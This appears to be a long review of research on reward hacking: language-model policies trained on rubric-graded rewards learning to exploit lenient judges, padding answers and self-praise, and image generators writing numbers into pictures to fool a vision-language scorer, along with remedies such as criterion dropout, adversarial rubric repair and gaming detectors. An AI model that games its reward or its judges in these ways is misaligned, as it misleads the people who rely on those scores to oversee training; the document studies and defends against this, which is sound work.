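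The judge marked every criterion correctly, but the rubric had no criterion for false claims. The judge would be at fault if it accepted "leave it for a while" as a stated time. A better judge would avoid that mistake, but it would still give Answer B full marks under the original rubric.

### Criteria that the judge credits by mistake

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured the two faults separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection.

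The training judge is the model whose scores are used as the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a weak training judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A reference judge takes no part in training but grades the same answers on the same criteria, so any gap between its scores and the training judge's comes from the judging. The study's reference judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

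Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge and subject | Wrong credits before training, as a share of all criteria | New credits that the panel rejected during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
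| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The figures in the last column are much higher than those in the middle one partly because the answers met few of the criteria. If an answer meets 25 of 100 criteria and the judge credits it with those and five others, the judge is wrong on only 5% of the criteria, but about 17% of the credits it gives (5 of 30) are wrong.

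With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after real progress had stopped. On the medical prompts, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36. The policy's score on HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by physicians, similarly rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and fell back to 0.277 by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in the same way.

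Mahmoud and colleagues also had a model sort 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36% of them, a judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, it credited something that the answer only implied or left unsupported, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or topic instead of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

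These figures depend on the panel being correct, but its members are also language models. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the panel members and other judges against medical and science experts on about 3,200 marks per subject. The panel members' macro-F1 scores ranged from 79.4 to 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored about 80, so this test gives no evidence that the panel was better. Some of the credits the panel rejected may have been right. Panel error is a less likely explanation for the rise under GPT-4o-mini, because the panel would have had to become steadily less accurate during training. GPT-4o-mini also agreed less with the experts, scoring 76.3 on medicine and 74.5 on science.

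### Finding a stopping point without a reference judge

Running three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a check that needs only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric in its prompt and without it. The measure is the average of

(log-probability per token without the rubric) − (log-probability per token with it)

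This measure is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the answers the policy writes without seeing the criteria become more like those it would write if it could see them. In all four runs, the measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so a developer relying on it would have had no reason to stop early.

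The untrained model could already satisfy most of the criteria when given them. It scored 0.75 on the medical prompts with the rubric in its prompt and 0.25 without it. Much of the training therefore seems to teach the policy what a typical rubric contains. The check measures progress in learning this, so a developer could not use it to detect that the rubric was missing something.

### Higher marks for worse answers

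To look for omissions in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with those from the untrained model, once using the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when grading by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it. A separate count that excludes ties gives 86% and 82%. On 70% of the prompts in that count, the panel preferred the trained policy with the rubric and the untrained model without it.

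The panel also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. In a sample of 500 rubrics, criteria that asked for a fact, a disclaimer or a feature of style carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that checked whether claims were true or whether something unwanted was absent carried only 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than foreseeing every way an answer could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer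 grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The rubric-free comparison favors shorter answers, however. Its instructions told the judge to rate conciseness as one of five qualities, and to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter answer without any. The scale for factual correctness also counted errors, so a longer answer with the same proportion of mistakes would get a lower rating. Mahmoud and colleagues found that as the policy met more "include this" criteria on a prompt, it made more wrong claims, but the share of its claims that were wrong did not rise. Part of the fall in correctness may therefore reflect length, though a patient who reads the whole answer would still read more false statements.

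A stronger judge also reduced this fault. In the medical runs, the overall rating fell by about 2.3 points with the weak judge and about 1 point with the strong one. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the science run with the strong judge, which came closest to parity, the trained policy won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons.

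The imbalance in the rubrics is a plausible cause of the remaining decline, but the evidence is correlational. On HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight is on correctness and unwanted content, the trained policy won under the rubric, contrary to the rubric-free verdict, on only 33% of prompts. But this was the same policy, which had not trained on HealthBench's rubrics, so the result does not show that balanced rubrics would have produced a better policy. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing this by changing the weights or adding criteria for specific faults. They trained each configuration only once.

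### Adding a known bias to the judge

A developer normally sees only the judge's score and has to guess how much of it reflects quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

As with label errors, the noise mostly averages out, but the policy can learn the bias. They define gaming as what happens when the average bias in the policy's answers rises while the answers' average true quality stays level or falls.

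To make both visible, Wang and colleagues added a bias of their own:

training score = ordinary judge's score + α × b

A second judge sets b to 1 if an answer has a chosen feature and to 0 if it doesn't. In the main experiments, α was 0.5. The features were certain words, a certain tone, a certain layout and self-praise. Qwen3.5 27B served as both judges. The policy, Qwen3 4B, trained on either VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, or HealthBench.

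Gaming appeared in six of the eight combinations. Its onset was the step at which the gap between the two scores and the frequency of the feature among high-scoring answers had both passed a threshold. The table also gives an odds ratio for the first 60 steps, which is above 1 if good answers tended to have the feature more often than poor ones and below 1 if less often. The last column gives a score on a test of the same skill (IFBench for VerInstruct).

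| Training data and rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Test score: before training / without added bias / with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 | 42.8 / 47.4 / 43.2 |
| HealthBench, words | 0.91 | 91 | 42.8 / 47.4 / 44.4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 42.8 / 47.4 / 36.1 |
| VerInstruct, words | 1.09 | 116 | 31.7 / 33.3 / 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 0.86 | 301 | 31.7 / 33.3 / 27.3 |
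| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 31.7 / 33.3 / 23.7 |

Within each dataset, gaming began later for features that were less common among good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that as the policy improves, it produces features associated with good answers more often, and so finds the bonus sooner. They suspect that the features in the other two combinations were too rare for the policy to discover in time. The policy usually adopted a feature quickly after discovering it. The required layout spread more slowly, probably because the policy had trouble producing it. When asked for it directly, Qwen3 4B produced it in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

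On HealthBench, the policies rewarded for tone or words still ended slightly better than they began, so gaming removed most of the benefit of training. The other four ended worse than the untrained model.

This method can only show faults in judging, because the ordinary judge uses the same rubric throughout. If the rubric omits something important, both scores will omit it. The "true quality" scores also come from a language model, which may have its own biases.

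Wang and colleagues used the known onsets to test an automatic detector, a language-model agent that reads the prompts, answers, rubrics and combined scores from a training run, but not the separate scores or the rewarded feature. The agent compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the policy is exploiting, counts how often that feature occurs, and narrows down when it began to spread. The best version was off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs, an average of 20 per run. General-purpose coding agents were off by a total of 198 to 420 steps, and simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three runs.

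The target was itself approximate, since different thresholds put the onset for the layout run anywhere from step 301 to step 443. All six runs contained gaming, so the comparison does not measure how often the detector would raise a false alarm.

### When a gap between judges is evidence

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked two judges' scores on prompts and rubrics that the policy had not trained on. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub. They tested the medical policies on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations, and the science policies on 368 ResearchQA questions.

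GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the reference judge, which graded test answers every 20 steps. Sonnet costs at least 20 times as much per token, so a developer might use the weaker GPT-4o-mini to grade every answer during training.

On the medical test, the reference judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. The training judge's score kept rising, to 72%, and the gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On the science test, the reference score fell by about 22 points from a peak of 67.5%.

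Yang, Guo and colleagues also measured the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the reference judge rejected. By step 600 this share was 41.5% on the medical test and 43.4% on the science test. The training judge rarely rejected a criterion that the reference judge accepted.

A large gap is not enough to show gaming. If one judge is 30 points more lenient than the other, the gap will be 30 points both before and after training. A fixed difference like this cannot make one score rise while the other falls.

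Fixed rates of error cannot do that either. Suppose that an answer truly meets a share q of its criteria, and that the training judge wrongly credits a share a of the unmet ones and misses a share b of the met ones. Its score will be

q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a = a + (1 − a − b)q

If a + b is less than 1, this score rises and falls with q. The gap between the score and q is a − (a + b)q, so q would have to fall by more than 15 points for the gap to widen by 15. The reference score on the medical test fell only about 3 points from its peak, so if it is a fair guide to q, the training judge must have become easier to fool as the policy changed.

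The reference judge is also a model, and its own errors might have changed instead. For example, it might be too harsh on the style that the policy was learning. Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves alone can't rule this out, so they also looked at the answers. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists with little content, and on the science test every answer reached the length limit. That supports the reference judge's lower marks, though it doesn't show that each mark was right.

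### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can learn a shortcut more easily if the same criteria reward it at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore randomly removed some of each rubric's criteria, usually 30% or 50%, before calculating the reward. They made a new selection at every step and always kept at least three criteria. They graded all answers to the same prompt on the same criteria, because GRPO compares those answers with each other. The tests used the full rubrics.

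An invented example shows how this changes the training signal. Suppose two answers are equally good by the full rubric. Each leads its group's average by 4 points, one because of a single criterion and the other because of four criteria that contribute 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is always either 4 or 0, while the second's is usually between 1 and 3. If the contribution of criterion k to the lead is d_k and the chance of dropping it is f, the variance of the lead is

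f(1 − f) Σ d_k²

This gives 4 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Answers that depend on one criterion therefore give a noisier training signal, which might slow the learning of narrow shortcuts. Yang, Guo and colleagues present this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

The table shows the reference judge's average scores between steps 400 and 600, after gaming had set in.

| Policy size | Medical: no dropout / 30% / 50% | Science: no dropout / 30% / 50% |
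|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 / 29.2 / 30.1 | 50.4 / 56.8 / 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 / 23.9 / 26.2 | 41.6 / 47.0 / 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 / 18.0 / 16.3 | 34.4 / 36.8 / 37.8 |

Dropout raised the late scores in all but one cell and reduced the share of wrongly credited criteria in every cell. With 60% of the criteria dropped, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy did slightly worse than with no dropout, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. A method that instead gave more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differed most scored 27.0, which was also worse than making no change.

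The science gains are fairly large and appear at all three model sizes, but the medical gains are less certain. Nearly every figure comes from a single run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout, which scored 26.2 and 23.1 in two runs. The second score is no better than the 23.2 scored without dropout.

The same problem affects a refinement called block dropout, which drops similarly worded criteria together. If two criteria cover nearly the same thing, dropping half of all criteria at random removes both only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, at least one remains and still rewards the same shortcut. Block dropout raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in the main comparisons, but the 2.8-point gain is measured against the weaker of the two 4-billion-parameter medical runs. In the earlier pair of runs, block dropout scored lower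 than ordinary dropout, at 25.1 compared with 26.2.

Dropout also slowed the decline without stopping it. On the science test, the 8-billion-parameter policy with 50% dropout peaked at 69.8 and then fell by 16.4 points. A developer who can afford a reference judge would do better to stop training near the peak, since even the policy without dropout scored 67.5 at its peak. Dropout is more useful to a developer who cannot tell when the peak has passed, though it does not add any criterion that the rubric lacks.

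### Repairing a rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find missing and vague criteria before the policy can exploit them. In one of their examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. A rubric that checks only the name of the capital gives it full marks. Their system, RubricArmor, searches for such answers in rounds:

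1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and states what is wrong with it.
2. A judge marks the answer by the rubric. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A second judge, which does not see the rubric, decides whether the stated fault is real and serious.
4. A repair model changes the rubric to catch the fault.
5. The system keeps the change if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria have survived.

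The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change. Hiding the rubric from the second judge is a form of independent labelling.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt gave the better answer the higher score in 70.1% of cases, counting ties as half. The best competing method reached 74.0% and RubricArmor 77.1%. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults without writing a flawed answer, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate faults. Most of the gain therefore depended on having a concrete bad answer that passed the rubric. The gain did not come from much longer rubrics, since the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66 in one set of tests.

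The repaired rubrics also led to better policies. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained three small Qwen models on 2,000 real user requests and compared five ways of writing the rubrics. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. For Qwen2.5 7B, the best competing method had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 (40.0% against 39.6%), but RubricArmor was ahead once the win rates were adjusted for length (33.6% against 31.9%).

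Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence against gaming, because padding is a common way to raise a score. They did not track both a training judge and a reference judge during training, as *Rubric Dropout* did, so it is unclear whether repaired rubrics keep the two judges' scores from diverging. The final judge, GPT-4.1, was also from the same model family as the training judge, GPT-4.1-mini. One model served as attacker, second judge, repairer and reviewer, so a fault it doesn't recognise could survive every round.

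Both remedies improved scores on HealthBench-Hard. Late in training, dropping half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's score from 28.2 to 30.1. RubricArmor raised Qwen2.5 7B's score to 32.2, compared with 29.6 for rubrics written directly from the prompt. The experiments used different policies, training prompts, judges and scoring rules, so these gains do not show which remedy works better. A developer could use both, since RubricArmor changes the rubric before training and dropping criteria changes how training uses it.

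### Testing rubrics on impossible tasks

A developer can also test whether a model writes safe rubrics before using them for training. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces 169 tasks that ask for a conclusion the supplied evidence cannot support. An honest answer has to say so, so a rubric that rewards a direct answer may reward a false one.

One task is to give an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The evidence includes no trials of preventing infection and no such probability. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet nevertheless required the false claim "0.0%" for full marks on one criterion, as if a lack of trials meant a lack of effect. An answer that claimed 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

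For each task, one model writes a rubric. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the rubric to grade that answer and a prepared honest one. Another copy of Opus checks the attacker's answer against a certificate, which states what the evidence does and does not allow. The rubric fails if the attacker's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

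Qin and colleagues tested eleven rubric writers on 150 tasks and also reported results for 45 especially difficult ones. They repeated the difficult tasks for three of the writers with an added instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence.

| Rubric writer | Rubrics that failed, 150 tasks | Difficult tasks | Difficult tasks, with added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% | 22% |
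| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 42% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% | not tested |

The instruction lowered all three rates, but only Sonnet's drop was statistically significant, and only before correcting for the three comparisons. The instruction may also have made the rubrics too favourable to refusals, which Qin and colleagues did not check in this experiment. Rubrics based on the certificates never failed on the 45 difficult tasks. The same certificates decided which answers were dishonest, which makes this result less impressive, but it still shows that much better rubrics are possible for these tasks.

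Testing a model's rubric writing only once can also mislead. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each difficult task, 27 of the 45 tasks had some rubrics that failed and some that held up. A developer would therefore need to test the particular rubrics that will supply the reward, not just choose a model with a low failure rate.

These tests involved no reinforcement learning. The attacker could read the rubric, while a policy in training usually has to discover what earns marks by trial and error. A rubric that failed the tests can therefore be exploited, but a given policy might never find the weakness. A stronger attacker might also exploit the rubrics that passed.

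The failure rates depend heavily on the model that checks the certificates. Qin and colleagues used the same 45 rubrics by Claude Opus 5 and the same attacks by GPT-5.5, and changed only the checking model. The failure rate was 33% with Opus 5, 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other two models also flagged all 15 attacks that Opus flagged, but all three used the same certificates, and an audit found mistakes in some of the prepared honest answers. It is unclear which rate is closest to the truth.

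## Images judged through a separate description

A judge that grades with a rubric sees the criteria as it reads the answer, so it may credit a point partly because the rubric lists it. Having a model describe the answer without seeing the criteria removes that influence, and some of the clearest practical tests of this approach come from image generation. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, can describe a picture without seeing the prompt that produced it. Developers have used such descriptions as captions for training image generators and as a step in scoring the generators' pictures.

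### Captions written from the picture

An image generator learns from pictures paired with captions, which act as the pictures' labels. Many captions in large datasets come from the web, often from the "alt-text" that a site attaches to a picture. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues, describes how they replaced most of these captions for DALL-E 3, an image generator OpenAI released in 2023.

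One of their examples is a photograph of a bathtub with the alt-text "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk". Other web captions name the main subject but leave out the background, the number and position of objects, or the writing in the picture. Betker and colleagues suspected that such captions were the reason image generators often ignored parts of a prompt. They replaced them in four steps:

1. They trained a captioner, a language model that predicts each word of a caption from the words before it and from a numerical summary of the picture. The summary came from CLIP, a model that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar when a picture and a text match.
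2. The captioner at first left out details, as the captions it had learned from did. They trained one version further on captions of the main subject alone, and another on long captions that also covered the surroundings, colours, style and any writing.
3. Both versions captioned every picture in the dataset.
4. While the image generator trained, a random draw decided whether each picture came with its synthetic caption or its original one.

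For the bathtub, the first version of the captioner produced the caption "a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor". The second version's caption also included three pendant lights, a window and a potted plant. The captioner worked from the picture, so it could not copy an advertisement.

DALL-E 3 was trained on 95% synthetic captions and 5% original ones. The original captions were meant to limit the generator's dependence on patterns in the synthetic ones. If every synthetic caption began with "a" or ended with a full stop, for example, the generator could do worse on prompts without that pattern.

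To measure the effect of the captions, Betker and colleagues trained three otherwise identical generators. One used only original captions, one used 95% short synthetic captions, and one used 95% descriptive ones. Each then drew 50,000 pictures from captions set aside for testing. The CLIP score of a picture with embedding z_i and a caption with embedding z_t is

100 × (z_i · z_t) / (‖z_i‖ ‖z_t‖)

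which is higher when the two point in similar directions. When the test used original captions, both generators trained on synthetic captions scored slightly higher than the one trained on originals. When it used descriptive captions, they scored much higher. In a further test of blends, 80%, 90% and 95% synthetic captions gave steadily better scores, though they stayed within about a point of each other. A 65% blend did so badly that the researchers dropped it partway through.

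The large gain on descriptive captions may partly reflect familiarity with the captioner's style, since the same captioner wrote both the training and test captions. The small gain on original captions is more convincing, because their style favoured the generator trained on originals. However, the captioner received each picture as CLIP embeddings and a CLIP model also did the scoring, so both could miss the same detail.

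The finished DALL-E 3 also followed prompts better than two other generators. Each generator made pictures from DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, and GPT-V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures, judged whether each picture matched its prompt. In a second run, GPT-4 first expanded each prompt into the kind of long description that DALL-E 3 had trained on, but GPT-V still judged the pictures against the original prompts.

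| Pictures judged correct | DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 70.4% | 49.0% | 46.9% |
| Prompts expanded by GPT-4 | 81.0% | 52.4% | 51.1% |

Human raters also judged that DALL-E 3's pictures followed prompts better. But Betker and colleagues warn against attributing the whole difference to the captions, because DALL-E 3 had many other improvements.

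### Errors that pass from the captioner to the generator

Betker and colleagues conclude from the CLIP scores that synthetic captions have no downside, but they also trace two of DALL-E 3's limitations to the captioner. The captioner was unreliable about the relative positions of objects, and DALL-E 3 is unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of" and "behind". The captioner also invented facts. Given a botanical drawing, it often made up a genus and species, even when the correct name was written on the drawing. It also invented or omitted the species of birds, and DALL-E 3 draws particular species unreliably.

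The published examples contain a similar problem. At least one of the captions for one photograph must be wrong, because the short caption mentions "a jar of rhubarb liqueur" while the descriptive caption refers to pieces of rhubarb "waiting to be pickled".

Nobody tested these explanations by training a generator with a better captioner. The explanation for species is more persuasive than the one for positions. Web captions often omit positions too, so a generator trained on them might have been no better at placing objects. But the alt-text of a botanical drawing may well give the plant's correct name, which a captioner that invents names would replace with a wrong one. A developer could keep some of the correct names by checking those in the original caption against the picture, though a checker that sees the name could wrongly accept it.

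### A description turned into a score

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, used descriptions to reward an image generator for following its prompt:

1. Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available generator, draws a picture for a prompt such as "a bear washing dishes". It starts from random noise and removes some of it in each of 50 steps.
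2. LLaVA, a vision-language model, receives the picture and the question "what is happening in this image?", but not the prompt.
3. A measure called BERTScore compares LLaVA's description with the prompt and returns the reward.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the noise-removing steps that led to high-scoring pictures more likely.

BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into an embedding that depends on its context. Black and colleagues used the recall version, which finds the closest match in the description for each word of the prompt and averages the similarities. If the prompt has n words p_i, the description has words d_j, and s is the similarity between two words, then

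recall = (1/n) Σ_i max_j s(p_i, d_j)

The table applies this to two descriptions, with invented similarities and without the word "a".

| Description | bear | washing | dishes | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bear standing in a kitchen | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| A cartoon bear washing plates in a flooded kitchen | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.97 |

The second picture scores higher because its description covers the whole prompt. "Cartoon" and "flooded" don't lower its score, since recall measures only whether the description contains what was in the prompt. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied had a similar gap, because most of their weight was on what an answer included.

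The training prompts combined 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. The pictures matched the prompts much better as training went on. Before training, Stable Diffusion never succeeded with "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would probably have failed because there was no success to reward. Its pictures for that prompt improved because it applied what it had learned from other prompts. It also improved on combinations outside the training set, such as "a capybara washing dishes".

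The evidence for these improvements is sample pictures and the BERTScore that training maximised. Black and colleagues note that a small change in the average score could correspond to a large change in quality, so the size of the increase is hard to interpret. The sample pictures are more persuasive, but they don't show how often the trained generator succeeded.

Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons or paintings, although the reward didn't require this. Black and colleagues suggest that the generator's training data contained far more children's book pictures of bears washing dishes than photographs of them. A cartoon may therefore have been the easiest way to draw the scene. A cartoon bear still satisfies the prompts, since they didn't specify a photograph, but a developer who wanted photographs would also have to reward realism.

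### Turtles with a number written above them

The method failed when Black and colleagues trained on prompts that asked for a number of animals. The generator learned to write something that resembled the number instead of drawing that many animals. One picture has "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. LLaVA treated such writing as evidence of the number. Researchers call deliberate exploitation of this mistake a typographic attack.

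LLaVA was not given the prompt, so the prompt could not directly influence its description. But the generator had the prompt and put a rough copy of it in the picture, which exposed LLaVA to the request. Leaving the request out of the describer's instructions therefore doesn't guarantee an independent description if the item being described can contain the request.

The generator can produce such writing by chance. Suppose one picture in 200 contains marks that LLaVA reads as the requested number. Black and colleagues collected 256 pictures in each round of training, so a round would have a 72% chance (1 − 0.995^256) of including at least one such picture, which training could then reinforce. The captioner for DALL-E 3 also misread pictures, but no process searched for pictures it would misread, so its errors entered the data only as often as the existing pictures happened to cause them.

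Betker and colleagues found that GPT-V did no better than chance at judging DrawBench pictures when the prompt required counting objects, even though none of the generators had trained against GPT-V. They also had people judge the pictures. Captions often leave out the number of objects, so a vision-language model trained on them has few examples of counting to learn from.

The comparison step may also have contributed. If the prompt asks for six turtles and LLaVA correctly reports eight, most of the description still matches. "Six" and "eight" appear in similar contexts, so a language model is likely to give them similar embeddings. If their similarity were 0.9, for example, the description would score 0.95, only 0.05 below a perfect match. Black and colleagues rescaled the rewards for each prompt to a standard spread, so a gap of 0.05 could still matter unless random variation in LLaVA's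 wording had a much larger effect on the score. For counting, a program that checks whether the reported number is six would give a much clearer signal, though it would not stop the generator from writing the number in the picture.

### How much the question gives away

Black and colleagues do not specify which question LLaVA received with the counting prompts. They give "what is happening in this image?" as a simple example and add that a developer could use any question. Later projects that train image generators use code that pairs each counting prompt with a direct question about how many of the animals are in the picture. Black and colleagues may well have used a direct question too, but this is unconfirmed. The failure therefore does not show whether open description is more or less vulnerable to written numbers than a direct question.

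Each kind of question has its own weakness:

| Question about the picture | What it reveals about the prompt "six turtles" | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does this picture show six turtles? | Everything | The model can agree without counting |
| How many turtles are in this picture? | The animal, but not the number | The answer covers nothing except the number |
| What is happening in this picture? | Nothing | The description may leave out the number |

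In its test, which was of the first kind, GPT-V received the picture and the caption together, gave its reasons in fewer than 50 words and answered "correct" or "incorrect". It was also instructed not to nitpick. Its poor counting results are therefore no evidence of how well it would have counted without seeing the caption.

A developer could combine the last two questions, using an open description to check the scene and a direct question to check the number. The developer could also ask what writing the picture contains. If the prompt had not asked for any writing, an answer such as "sixx ttutttas" would be a sign that the count might have come from the writing. This kind of reporting is possible, since the captioner for DALL-E 3 had learned to include prominent words in its captions. But each new answer used in the reward also adds a source of mistakes that the image generator can learn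 to exploit.

Black and colleagues knew of no general method for preventing such failures. For the results they displayed, they looked through the saved versions of each generator and chose the last one before it began to deteriorate. *Training diffusion models with reinforcement learning* (Black, 2023), an article for a wider audience, adds that training on any of the rewards eventually destroyed all meaningful content in the pictures. The description reward therefore led to this failure as well as to the written numbers.

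A reward without a separate description also ran into trouble first on a counting prompt. In another experiment, Black and colleagues trained a generator on four prompts using ImageReward, which learned from human preferences and compares the picture with the prompt directly. They checked the pictures with an aesthetic scorer, which predicts how attractive people will find them. Within 25,000 scored pictures, the aesthetic score had begun to fall for "four wolves in the park", but not clearly for the prompts about colour, location or a pair of animals. Because this score measures attractiveness, its fall does not show whether the number of wolves was right. Black also reports that the aesthetic scorer turned out to contain an error, which makes the result less certain.

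### Image scorers in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have trained the same generator against open descriptions, specific questions and several scorers to see which is hardest to game. More recent experiments answer parts of the question.

*Towards Better Alignment* (2025) reused LLaVA and BERTScore with the same version of Stable Diffusion and compared this reward with CLIPScore, which measures the similarity between the picture and the prompt directly. It recommends CLIPScore because BERTScore was unstable. A description adds variation, since two accurate descriptions of the same picture can use different words and receive different scores. But the experiment used the same two measures as rewards and as tests of alignment, so it is better evidence about which reward is easier to optimise than about which resists gaming.

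Comparing the image directly with the prompt does not prevent gaming either. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined rewards for attractiveness or human preference and rewards for consistency with the prompt. Generators trained on either kind learned to draw unrealistic artifacts that received high scores. These artifacts are a different fault from writing "sixx" above the turtles. A consistency scorer could correctly find everything the prompt requested in a picture full of distorted shapes, just as BERTScore's recall would ignore the word "flooded".

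The paper's remedy is another scorer, ArtifactReward, which measures the quality the existing rewards miss. Adding it to those rewards made the pictures more realistic and reduced gaming in several training set-ups. This is the best direct evidence that an additional scorer helps, though it supports adding a scorer for a known fault more than adding scorers in general.

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) includes a narrow kind of separate description, a reward based on optical character recognition (OCR). A program reads the text in a picture, and the reward depends on how well it matches the text the prompt requested. The developer wants this text in the picture, so a generator cannot cheat by adding it. But the program reports nothing else about the picture, and optimising this reward made the pictures slightly less attractive. Optimising PickScore, a scorer based on human preferences,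 tended to reduce image quality. Both problems remained even with the paper's own method, an adversarial reward that keeps training the scorer to tell generated pictures from reference pictures.

The paper had more success with an adversarial reward based on DINO, a general-purpose vision model. It reports improvements across its tasks, including more accurate text, and concludes that such a model gives broader and more reliable guidance than scorers trained on preferences. Comparing images with reference pictures can penalise distortions that no question mentions. It is less obviously suited to checking a prompt for exactly six turtles, because a picture of eight can look just as realistic.

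*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) also trains generators on several rewards. It argues that stopping early only halts training before the collapse and doesn't remove the cause. For the turtle prompts, a developer would still need a person to count the animals in a random sample of pictures.

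## Pretraining text marked with behaviour tags

DALL-E 3's captioner wrote new labels for existing pictures. Developers can similarly label existing text and use the labels during pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Much of this text comes from the web and contains insults, lies and bad code, so the model learns to write those too.

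A developer could delete the bad text, but Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, point out that this costs the model some of its abilities and can make it less robust. They tested several methods that keep the bad text and teach the model to tell it apart from the rest. The best of them was conditional training:

1. A classifier or another program scores every sentence of a document, or every line of code.
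2. The developer puts a "good" tag before each sentence that reaches a chosen score and a "bad" tag before each of the others.
3. The model trains on all the text with its tags, and so learns which kind of text follows which tag.
4. When the model is in use, the developer starts its output with a "good" tag.

If a share g of the sentences has the "good" tag, the collection is a mixture of two distributions:

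P(x) = g × P(x|good) + (1 − g) × P(x|bad)

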